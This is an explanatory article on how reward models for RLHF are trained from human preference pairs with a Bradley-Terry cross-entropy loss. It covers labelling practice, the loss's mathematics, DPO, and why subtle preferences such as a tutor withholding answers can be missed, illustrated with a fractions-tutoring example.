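# Training reward models on human comparisons with cross-entropy loss, and why they can miss subtle preferences

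## What a reward model is and why it is trained on comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes an AI system's output and its context, such as a chatbot's reply and the question before it, and returns one number. This score estimates how well people would like that output compared with others. To train the network, developers have people choose between two replies to the same question, then adjust the network until its scores predict such choices. They then use the scores to train a second system, the policy, which is the AI whose behaviour they want to shape. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

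During this training, the policy receives only the reward model's score, not the human judgments behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, therefore calls the reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measure. The labels may come from hired annotators, experts, another AI or an automatic checker, and their source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

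### Goals nobody can write down

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes to get higher rewards. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most tasks people want machines to do have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one. A simple formula that roughly captures the task often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted.

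The same difficulty arises with language. Suppose a pupil adds one half and one third and writes two fifths. The teacher wants a tutoring program to reply with a question like "Is two fifths more or less than the half you started with?", which leads the pupil towards the mistake without giving the solution. Another reply sets out the whole solution in numbered steps, correct and well worded, with five sixths in bold at the end. The teacher prefers the question and can explain why in one sentence, but that sentence is hard to turn into a formula. A rule against replies that contain the answer would allow a reply that does every step except the last, and a bonus for asking questions would reward "Can you see that it makes five sixths?", which gives the answer away.

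The preference also has exceptions. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) had four annotators compare tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes and then agree on an order of priorities. Factual correctness came first, then pointing to the mistake, then guiding the pupil step by step with questions or hints. Withholding the final answer ranked lower. When the conversation showed that hints had already failed, the guidelines favoured giving the solution, so the formula would have to detect that as well.

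Some alternatives to the formula need no reward model. People can write good replies for the program to imitate, and developers do collect such examples. But imitation doesn't work when nobody can demonstrate the behaviour, as with a robot that has many joints and a body very different from a human's. A person could also reward every attempt by hand, but Christiano and colleagues ruled this out as impractical because their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they had people judge less than 1% of what the system did and trained a network to predict their judgements for the rest.

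### Why people compare instead of giving marks

Judging a reply is usually easier than writing one. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core reason why comparison data work so well, and thinks it holds for AI judges as well as people. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, call this difference the generation-verification gap and built a training method on it, which they tried on creative writing and health questions.

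People judge by comparing responses because it is hard to score them consistently. The teacher may give the leading question a seven out of ten on Monday and an eight on Friday, and a colleague may never go above six, yet both would pick the question over the worked solution every time. In their experience running the project, Christiano and colleagues found it "much easier" in some domains for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

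"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested whether a network learns better from comparisons or from scores when a computer supplies both without error. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the exact numbers were hard to fit. On Atari games, neither method consistently won. So some of the advantage of comparisons, where it exists, has nothing to do with human psychology, because comparisons can be easier for a network to learn from.

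Labellers often record more than a bare choice. In the 2017 experiments they could also call two clips equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them, and pairs they couldn't compare were left out of the data. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies his book, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude, on which the labeller has to lean one way. Almost everyone then reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected". The result is a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt or task and a label for the one the person chose. In the tutor's case, the pupil's sum is the prompt, the leading question is the chosen output and the worked solution is the rejected one.

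### The three steps

RLHF proper has three steps: people compare outputs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. (Lambert's own count of three begins earlier, with instruction tuning, in which a language model imitates written examples until it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text.)

To collect comparisons, developers take a large set of prompts, have a model write two or more replies to each, and show the replies to labellers. The replies should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently and the reward model will later score the writing of the model in training. Labellers follow long instructions that cover many corner cases. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data company costs about half a million dollars, and expects the buyer to throw away a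 good part of the early batches.

Developers usually build a reward model from a copy of the instruction-tuned language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a single number. They run both replies of each preference pair through the network and adjust it so that the chosen reply scores higher than the rejected one. The loss determines how much each pair changes the network. Most reward models use a cross-entropy loss that follows from Bradley and Terry's statistical model of choice. The purpose of this training is to produce a network that can score replies no person has compared.

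In the last step, people no longer compare replies. The policy writes several replies to a new prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If the reward model scores leading questions above worked solutions, the tutor will ask more leading questions. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its original version. A simpler method is to have the policy write many replies, keep only the ones the reward model scores highest, and train the policy to imitate them.

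According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe others copied, was trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and the final step used another set of about 31,000 prompts. Later projects repeat the process several times, with new comparisons of the newer model's replies.

### From paired comparisons to ChatGPT

Reward models use statistics that are much older than the neural networks they are built on. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for estimating a score for each item from the results of paired comparisons. Chess ratings use a similar idea, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

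Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind brought this idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Earlier researchers had trained machines on human ratings and rankings, but for much simpler tasks. The team used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true score from the learning system. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each, and said which clip was better, taking three to five seconds per answer. With 700 answers, the robots came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. The Atari games took 5,500 answers and the results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, however, training on human answers worked better than training on the true score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, which the true score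 didn't count.

The most telling demonstration used a task with no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour, without anyone having to define a backflip. The paper puts the cost of 5,000 labels at about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, far less than today's labeling contracts.

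Lambert then traces the method's spread to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* appeared in 2019 and established much of the vocabulary still in use. Over the next three years, researchers applied the method to summaries of articles and then of whole books, to answers that draw on web searches or cite their evidence, and to open dialogue. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions in general. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same method, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

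### Where comparisons are still in use

RLHF no longer dominates the later stages of training as it did in 2023. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. This requires no labellers or reward model, but it works only when there is a right answer. According to Lambert's lecture, developers use preferences when there isn't one, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

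So developers tend to use the two methods together. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made verifiable rewards famous, finished its training with a mixture of reasoning problems whose answers were checked and reward models for general preferences. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists both kinds of reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models. The smaller one was trained with verifiable rewards only, so a developer can leave out the comparison stage. Lambert notes that comparisons are also used outside text, by companies such as Midjourney that show users several images for each request and train on their choices.

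Some newer reward models take a different form but are still trained on comparisons. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) writes out a judgement before it gives scores, and it was trained to do so on human preference data, including votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same data and the same kind of judge. Other developers use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a given prompt, but the models that write or apply them also tend to be trained on preference pairs. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses pairs to train both the rubric writer and the network that applies the rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric writer on human choices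 between long research reports and finds that those choices are the main source of its improvement.

Reward models that output a single number without commentary are also still being built. In 2026, Petukhova and Kochmar built one for tutoring on a language model with half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It agreed with human annotators on 74% of test pairs, more often than larger general-purpose reward models did. The leading companies don't publish how they divide the work between human comparisons, AI comparisons and checkers, so this is mostly unknown.

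### What makes an objective subtle

Lambert's book says that preference training is largely about style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". That phrase is loose, and "subtle objective" is not an established term in the field. As a working definition, a subtle objective is a criterion that matters to the people concerned but is rare in the data, affects only a small part of the output, is hard to notice, or matters to only some of them. Such a criterion can still be clear and important. The teacher's wish is clear and decides whether the reply is any good for the teacher, yet it can be subtle in all four ways.

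If the tutor shares its reward model with a general assistant, most of the comparisons will be about emails, recipes and code, where the person asked for a complete answer. Few will involve a pupil, and fewer still will compare a hint with a solution. There may be almost none in which a pupil is still stuck after three hints and should now see the solution.

The difference can also be only a few words. For example, two replies may both tell the pupil to look for a common denominator, but one adds "which is six". Petukhova and Kochmar give a real example about the name for a five-sided shape. One reply prompts the pupil to recall the right prefix, while the other is warmer and gives away part of the answer. The two replies received the same total score when every criterion counted equally.

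A hurried labeller may notice only that both replies are correct and friendly. The labeller has to work through the sum and imagine the pupil's next move to notice that one reply leaves the pupil nothing to do. Careful annotation can also miss this difference. The tutoring benchmark used in Petukhova and Kochmar's study has a category for whether a reply provides guidance, but that category does not distinguish a leading question from a detailed explanation.

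People also want different things. A parent helping with homework late at night or a pupil with an exam in the morning may prefer the full solution. Petukhova and Kochmar measured agreement among their four annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 1.0 on pairs that differed clearly in quality and 0.62 on close pairs, and they trace one of the disagreements to different views of good teaching. All four annotators had at least a master's degree in computer science or language processing. A panel of schoolteachers or parents might well have disagreed in other ways.

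## How the cross-entropy loss turns choices into scores

A preference pair records which of two replies somebody picked, but not how good either reply was. Getting scores from it therefore requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Developers usually take this assumption from the Bradley-Terry model, which lets them calculate how probable the recorded choices would be under any set of scores. They then look for the scores that make those choices most probable.

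### From strengths to probabilities

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive number, its strength. If item A has strength p_A and item B has strength p_B, the chance that a person picks A is A's share of the total:

P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An item of strength 3 should therefore beat an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Statisticians call strength latent because they can't observe it directly and have to infer it from the choices. The formula is older than its name. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 and wrote of "playing strengths".

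Strengths have to be positive, but a neural network's output can be any number. Developers therefore let the network output the logarithm of the strength, and this is the score r. Replacing each strength with exp(r) and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals one half at zero. Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability. Suppose a reward model scores the tutor's leading question at 1.2 and the worked solution at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.690, so the model predicts that people will choose the leading question about 69 times in 100.

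The difference between the two scores is also the log odds of the choice, the logarithm of the probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B. Log odds add, which means odds multiply, so the model can predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose teachers compare a leading question (A), a hint that names the common denominator (B) and a full worked solution (C). They pick A over B in 75 of 100 choices, or odds of 3 to 1, and B over C in 60 of 100, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The model then predicts odds of 4.5 to 1 for A over C, or about 82 choices in 100. If the teachers picked A over C only 65 times, no three scores could reproduce all three results, and the fit would be a compromise. The fit would be even worse if the preferences ran in a circle, with most teachers picking A over B, B over C and C over A.

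### From probabilities to the loss

If the choices in a dataset are independent of one another, the probability of the whole set of labels is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. This product is the likelihood, and the best-fitting scores are those that make it as large as possible. Developers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, then flip the sign and average over the pairs. Each preference pair contributes

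loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the network scores the teacher's chosen reply 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, it gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.690, and the loss is −log 0.690, or 0.371. If the scores were swapped, that probability would be only 0.310, and the loss would be 1.171.

Lambert points out that maximising the average log probability is a different goal from maximising the average probability. If one reward model gives two recorded choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives both 0.5, the average probability is 0.5 for each model. But the average loss is 1.204 for the first and 0.693 for the second, because the first model's confident mistake raises the loss more than its confident success lowers it.

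Cross-entropy measures how far a predicted distribution is from an observed one. Christiano and colleagues wrote the loss in a fuller form, where each label is a pair of weights, μ(1) and μ(2), that sum to 1. The loss is −μ(1) log P(1 over 2) − μ(2) log P(2 over 1). When the person picks one output, it gets all the weight, so one term vanishes and the shorter formula remains. The fuller form can also represent a tie, by giving both outputs equal weight.

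The training algorithm uses the slope of the loss to reduce it. If d is the difference r_chosen − r_rejected, the derivative of −log σ(d) is σ(d) − 1, which is the negative of the probability that the network gave to the choice the person didn't make.

| Score difference d | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Slope σ(d) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | −0.982 |
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | −0.690 |
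| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | −0.310 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.018 |

A score depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers in the network. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers is σ(d) − 1 multiplied by the difference between the two scores' gradients (chosen minus rejected). A training step moves the numbers in the opposite direction, which raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected reply's. The step is large for badly misranked pairs and close to zero for pairs that the network already ranks correctly with confidence.

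When many people judge the same pair and disagree, these pushes eventually balance. For the 75 teachers who picked A over B and the 25 who picked B, the pushes cancel when the model predicts a 0.75 probability that A is preferred, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.10. An average loss of 0.562 remains however long training continues. So with enough labels per pair, training with this loss recovers the share of people who made each choice.

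Most pairs have only one label, so nothing within the pair stops the difference between the two scores from growing. Fang and colleagues describe the extreme case from classical statistics, in which an item that wins every comparison gets an infinite score. Christiano and colleagues reduced the problem by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better than the other. Under this assumption, the predicted probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss on a single label can't exceed about 3.0.

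### Logistic regression on differences

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from measured features. Here, the features are differences between the two outputs.

Suppose two numbers describe each of the tutor's replies: how many steps it leaves for the pupil, and its length in hundreds of words. The leading question leaves two steps and has 20 words, so its features are 2 and 0.2. The worked solution leaves none and has 120 words, so its features are 0 and 1.2. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives 2 and −1. If the regression has learned a weight of 0.5 for steps and 0.2 for length, the score difference is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the probability is again 0.690. The scores are now 1.04 and 0.24 instead of 1.2 and 0.4, but the prediction is the same because it depends only on their difference.

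In a reward model, the features are the thousands of numbers in the network's internal vector for a reply, and the last layer combines them into a score, as the two weights did here. If the vectors for two replies are nearly the same, their scores will usually be close too. The main difference from textbook regression is that training normally changes the features as well, because the gradient flows back through the whole language model.

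### When the output is a sequence of actions

A robot's clip consists of many moments, and the person judges it as a whole. Christiano and colleagues had the network give a reward to each time step, from what the system observed and what it did, and took the sum as the clip's score:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)

If one clip's three steps have rewards of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and another's have 0.3, 0.0 and 0.1, the sums are 1.2 and 0.4. The probability and the loss are then the same as for the tutor's two replies. Using a plain sum assumes that the person doesn't care when things happen in the clip; the paper mentions discounting as a reasonable alternative.

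The reward model therefore has to learn rewards for every step in two clips from one label, and a single comparison can't show whether the first clip won because of its second step or its third. Comparisons of other clips can separate the effects of these steps if the same steps appear alongside different ones. Reward models for chatbots mostly avoid this problem by giving one score to the whole reply, but a version of it remains because each label covers everything in the reply.

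### What developers do in practice

The scalar head is the small layer that outputs the score. It usually takes its input from the last token of the reply, the only position where the network has processed the entire prompt and reply. The loss is one line in Lambert's example code, and he says most of the engineering effort goes into feeding in the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the same construction. The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing and partly because training one as large as the policy could be unstable.

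InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. When the team shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each reply appeared in several pairs. The team instead processed all the pairs for a prompt together and averaged their losses. The network then had to score each reply only once, and it predicted held-out choices much better.

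Most of the replies came from models trained on written demonstrations, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues selected their pairs more deliberately, by training several reward models and asking people about the clips on which those models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made performance worse. Lambert says the most common practice today is to train for one pass over the data, or one epoch, again because of overfitting.

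Developers then measure pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen reply higher. Guessing gives 50%. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on choices by labellers in their training data and 69.6% on choices by other labellers. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual maximum at 60% to 75%. The small tutoring reward model of 2026 reached 74% on a different test.

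Disagreement among labellers limits how high these figures could be for any network. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they chose independently, a perfect predictor's accuracy would be between 73% (if some pairs are coin tosses and the rest are unanimous) and 84% (if every pair is equally contentious). The reward model could therefore have been anywhere from about as good as possible to some ten points short, and we can't tell where in that range it fell from the agreement rate alone. The average accuracy also doesn't show whether the model's errors were scattered at random or concentrated in one kind of pair, such as the few in which a pupil needed a hint.

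### What the scores don't tell

Adding 5 to both scores in a pair doesn't change their difference, so the loss stays the same. In classical applications, the players' scores are therefore determined up to one shared constant, as long as a chain of comparisons links every player to every other. In preference data for language models, people compare replies to the same prompt, so no chain links the tutor's replies to a draft of an email, and each prompt has its own constant.

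*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt x. Equivalent reward functions predict the same choices, and they lead to the same best policy in reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The difference is harmless for those purposes, but it matters when someone treats a score as an absolute grade. A tutoring reply with a score of 1.2 may be worse by any human standard than an email with a score of 0.9.

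Developers set the overall level of the scores by convention. OpenAI's team shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, while Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to have an average of zero and a constant spread. The InstructGPT shift adds the same number to every score, whatever the prompt, so it can't make scores for different prompts comparable.

The loss does fix the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would change the prediction in the tutor's example from 69% to 83%, which would fit the labels worse if 69% was right. The difference between two scores is measured in log odds and shows how reliably people pick one reply over the other.

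### What the model assumes about people

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out what would have to be true of labellers for the logistic formula to hold. (The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 as *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*.) They assume that each reply has one true value for its prompt, and that a labeller adds a personal bias to each reply's value and picks the reply with the higher total. They also assume that the difference between the two biases varies at random, following a bell-shaped logistic distribution with the same width for every pair.

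Under these assumptions, a labeller picks A whenever A's value exceeds B's by more than the bias in favour of B, which happens with probability σ(r_A − r_B). Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives an alternative model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. People choose between the two curves for convenience and a slightly better fit, and the choice makes little difference to reward modelling.

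The other assumptions matter more. Assuming that each reply has one true value means the model needs far fewer numbers. Ten replies allow 45 different comparisons, each with its own probability, and the model has to reproduce all of them from nine independent score differences. The assumption also means that if a teacher wants a hint and a pupil with an exam tomorrow wants the solution, the model treats their disagreement as noise around a single value.

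Because the width is constant, the probability of a choice depends only on the score difference, so the fitted scores can't separate how many labellers prefer a reply from how much better it is. If everybody prefers the version of a reply without a spelling mistake, the fitted difference is large, even though the mistake is trivial. If 60% of labellers pick the reply that makes the pupil think and the others overlook that quality, the fitted difference is 0.41, however much the quality matters to the teacher.

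### How one comparison per reply can be enough

A chatbot's reply typically appears in only one comparison, so a preference dataset with N replies often has N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the public Arena site, where 130 chatbots had been through more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. If each reply's score could be set independently, training would push the winner's score in each pair towards plus infinity and the loser's towards minus infinity.

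A reward model avoids this because it computes all its scores with one function of the reply's features. Training on a comparison between two hints about fractions therefore also shifts the scores of other hints about fractions, including hints that nobody has written yet. Statisticians tried this idea soon after Bradley and Terry, and by 1973 one version computed a team's strength as a weighted sum of known facts about the team.

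Sun and colleagues proved that this works for neural networks as the number of comparisons grows. They take as given an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a prompt and its reply. They assume that the true value is a smooth function of the embedding, that labellers seldom face pairs with a nearly certain outcome, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. Under these assumptions, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and the score differences approach the true differences over most of the embedding space.

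The proof shows that the method approaches the right target as the data grows, but the guaranteed rate depends on the number of dimensions in the embedding. With 1,000 dimensions and moderately smooth preferences (2 for smoothness and 1 for regularity, in the paper's terms), doubling the data shrinks the main term of the error bound by about 0.3%. Real networks presumably do much better than this worst case, since preferences don't vary freely in a thousand directions, but the theorem doesn't show that any realistic number of comparisons is enough. It also assumes that the embedding captures everything people care about. If a hint and a disguised solution have the same embedding, they get the same score however many comparisons the model is trained on.

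The proof also gives a practical reason to compare replies of similar quality. When one reply is almost certain to be chosen, a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the score difference. Raising the probability from 50% to 51% changes the score difference by 0.04, but raising it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70.

### If only the order matters

Sun and colleagues ask whether a reward model needs accurate score differences. Developers often use one to pick the best of many replies, and scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3 work as well for this as 100, 2 and 1 because they rank the replies in the same order. The model only has to give better replies higher scores, which the paper calls order consistency. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss is one way to achieve this, but it also fits the probabilities, which may be harder than the task requires.

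An alternative to training on pairs is to label every chosen reply "won" and every rejected reply "lost", then train an ordinary classifier to predict each reply's label separately. The classifier's predicted log odds of winning serve as the reply's score. Any off-the-shelf classifier will work, including decision trees, which don't fit easily into a loss that runs two replies through the same network.

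The order of the scores is enough for picking the single best reply, as the paper says, but in reinforcement learning with the usual penalty, the size of the differences matters too. The best policy then gives each reply its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the total is one, where r is the reply's score and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose only two replies are possible, they start out equally likely, and β is 1. If their scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the policy gives the first reply 69% of the time. Doubling both scores raises this to 83%, even though their order stays the same.

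To compare the methods, the team ran more than 12,000 set-ups. They used three small open language models (two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B), each with and without fine-tuning, and two of Anthropic's public datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. In place of labellers, they used existing "golden" reward models and added random errors that made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. They then trained small networks or decision trees on fixed embeddings to learn scores from 5,000 to 40,000 of these labels. Each trained reward model was used to pick the highest-scoring of 500 replies, and the team used the golden model to measure how much better the picks were than the language model's ordinary output.

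The classifiers did better overall. Wrong labels reduced their performance less, and at a moderate error rate they outperformed the Bradley-Terry models at every dataset size tested. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but human labels probably have a higher error rate than that. By the same calculation as before, InstructGPT's agreement rate implies that between 16% and 27% of individual choices went against the majority.

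The simulated labellers made errors according to the logistic formula, so the Bradley-Terry models did worse even though their assumption about noise was correct. This suggests a difficulty in learning from limited, noisy data. The experiments don't show what happens when the assumption is wrong, as it may well be with people. Picking the best of 500 also uses only the order of the scores, which suits a method designed to get the order right. It is not known whether that method's advantage would survive reinforcement learning, or training a whole language model instead of a small network on top of one. Lambert reports that most preference tuning still uses Bradley-Terry models and that none of the many modified losses has become standard.

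The team also built two datasets from sets of ten replies to a prompt, one pairing the best and worst replies and the other pairing the middle two. More important for subtle objectives, training on the middle pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model. Labellers' errors explain the failure, because the smaller the true difference between two replies, the closer the label is to a coin toss. This result is in tension with the proof's advice, which treats close pairs as the informative ones. Both can be right, because close pairs would be informative with enough labels for the errors to average out, but a dataset with one label per pair doesn't have enough. Ordinary random pairs had score differences nearly as small as those of the middle pairs.

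Sun and colleagues propose comparing replies to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. This helped substantially in their simulations, most of all when replies to the same prompt were alike. It's less clear that people could make these comparisons. A golden reward model gives every reply a score, so it can compare a hint about fractions with an apology to a landlord, but a teacher asked which is better might find the question meaningless. The golden models' scores are also doubtful for such comparisons. If these models learned from pairs that shared a prompt, as most reward models do, their training didn't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another.

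### The same loss without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the loss but doesn't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy, in which a reply's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and solve it for the score. The result is r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the probability that the policy gives to the reply and π_ref is the probability that its original version gave. Both replies in a preference pair have the same prompt, so the extra term cancels in −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The policy can then train directly on the preference pairs, with no scalar head or reinforcement learning. With β at 0.5, a score difference of 0.8 means that training has made the chosen reply about five times as likely, relative to the rejected one, as it was at the start. The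 gradient is still weighted by the probability given to the wrong choice, and when the team left this weight out, the language model could degenerate into useless text. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as the gains. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, DPO can express every preference that a Bradley-Terry reward model can. It can't express any others, and it keeps the single score per reply and the same assumption about noise.

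## What a choice does and does not reveal about the person's objective

Suppose labellers compare the tutor's leading question with its worked solution a hundred times and pick each one fifty times. A Bradley-Terry model can fit this result only by giving the two replies the same score, so the reward doesn't push the policy towards either one. The replies may be about equally good, but the split would look the same if the question was much better for the pupil and the labellers didn't notice and picked more or less at random.

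Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls these situations "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and argues that hidden differences are the dangerous ones. A fluent answer that subtly misleads may be far worse than an honest one and still be chosen half the time.

### Default, attention and true difference

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of a choice equal the difference between two scores. Xing replaces this with

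observed log odds = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is how much more the labeller would value one reply than the other after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that sets how strongly this difference affects the choice. The default is a leaning towards one reply for reasons other than its value, such as its position on the screen or its familiar format. Both attention and the default can vary from pair to pair.

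If the true difference is 4, the default is 0, and attention is 1, labellers pick the better reply 98% of the time. If attention falls to 0.1, the log odds fall to 0.4 and they pick it only 60% of the time. With no attention, they pick it half the time.

The formula comes from rational inattention, an idea in economics that people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of getting information, and stop looking when more effort no longer seems worthwhile. In the standard mathematical version, the best strategy gives a logistic formula in which the true difference is divided by the effort required per unit of information, so attention is one over that effort. If it takes twice as much effort to learn how each reply would affect the pupil, attention halves.

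Xing acknowledges that this derivation doesn't fully justify the formula. The economic theory describes choices given particular facts, and extending it to overall choice rates is an assumption. Economists call such an equation a reduced form, meaning that theory motivates it but doesn't strictly imply it. The formula also assumes that the labeller would reach a definite judgement after enough thought, which may not be true of every question.

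If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the Bradley-Terry scores are the true values multiplied by a constant, and the ranking is correct. Defaults can cause errors even when the model fits perfectly. For example, if labellers favour concise replies by default, and this adds a fixed amount to each reply's appeal, the reward model can reproduce their choices exactly by adding that amount to the scores. The fit would not show that part of the score is unrelated to what the labellers wanted.

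### Why labels alone can't separate the three

Suppose labellers choose the leading question 60 times in 100, which gives log odds of about 0.4. Three different explanations predict the same choices. The question may be better by 0.4, with attention at 1 and no default. It may be better by 4, with attention at 0.1 and no default. Or it may be worse by 1, with attention at 1 and a default of 1.4 in its favour.

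Xing proves that for any true values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice rates exactly. Even without defaults, any values that agree with the majority in each pair will fit if attention can vary freely between pairs. A larger network or more labels of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity. Developers would need to restrict how attention and defaults vary, or measure something other than the choice.

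Low attention also makes learning slow when its level is known and there is no default. To tell whether one reply is better or worse than another by a given amount, the number of labels has to grow in proportion to

1 / (attention² × difference²)

If the true difference is 1 and the error rate must be at most 5%, the bound requires at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when attention is 0.1. Labels on many similar pairs might work as well as repeated labels on one pair, but a general assistant's dataset may not contain 325 comparisons of hints with solutions.

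This changes which comparisons are worth paying for. If a pair splits evenly because nobody is attending to the difference, each label is a coin toss. A developer who keeps buying labels for the most uncertain pairs may therefore learn very little from them, even though pairs that split near 50–50 give the most information about the score difference in ordinary logistic regression. Xing concludes that fewer labels from people who can see the difference may be worth more than many from people who can't.

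### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

The ambiguity can cause problems even when most labellers pick the better reply in every pair. Xing gives an example with three items, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, labellers compare each pair equally often, and a small number ε sets the size of the log odds.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Observed log odds | Fitted score difference |
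|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

For the tutor, A could be the leading question, B a hint that names the common denominator, and C the same hint followed by the finished sum. B and C differ only in their last line, so labellers easily notice that C gives away the answer. Comparing A with B or C takes more thought because A uses a different approach.

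The observed log odds are positive in all three pairs, so most labellers choose correctly each time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds for A over B and B over C should add up to the log odds for A over C. Here they add up to 6ε, but the log odds for A over C are ε, so the trained rewards can't match all three pairs exactly and have to be a compromise.

When the log odds are small, minimising the cross-entropy loss is nearly the same as minimising the squared errors in the score differences. With C's score set to zero and the other two written as a and b, the quantity to minimise is

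(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the slopes for a and b to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, which ranks B above A. The fit spreads the inconsistency of 5ε equally over the three pairs, and each pair's share of 5ε/3 is enough to outweigh the narrow majority for A over B.

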